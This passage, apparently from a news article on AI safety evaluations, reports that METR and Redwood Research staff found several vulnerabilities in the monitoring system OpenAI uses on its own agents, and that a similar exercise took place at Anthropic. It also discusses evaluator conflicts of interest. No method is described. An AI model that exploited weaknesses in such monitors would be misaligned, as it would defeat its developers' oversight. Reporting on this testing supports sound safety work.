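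Deep access has already produced findings that public prompts could not. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. Customers never see these monitoring systems, so the weaknesses don't show up in a model's published outputs.

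These arrangements remain voluntary, and the companies choose their assessors. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and the public is unlikely to notice lenient testing of a capability that only insiders can see.
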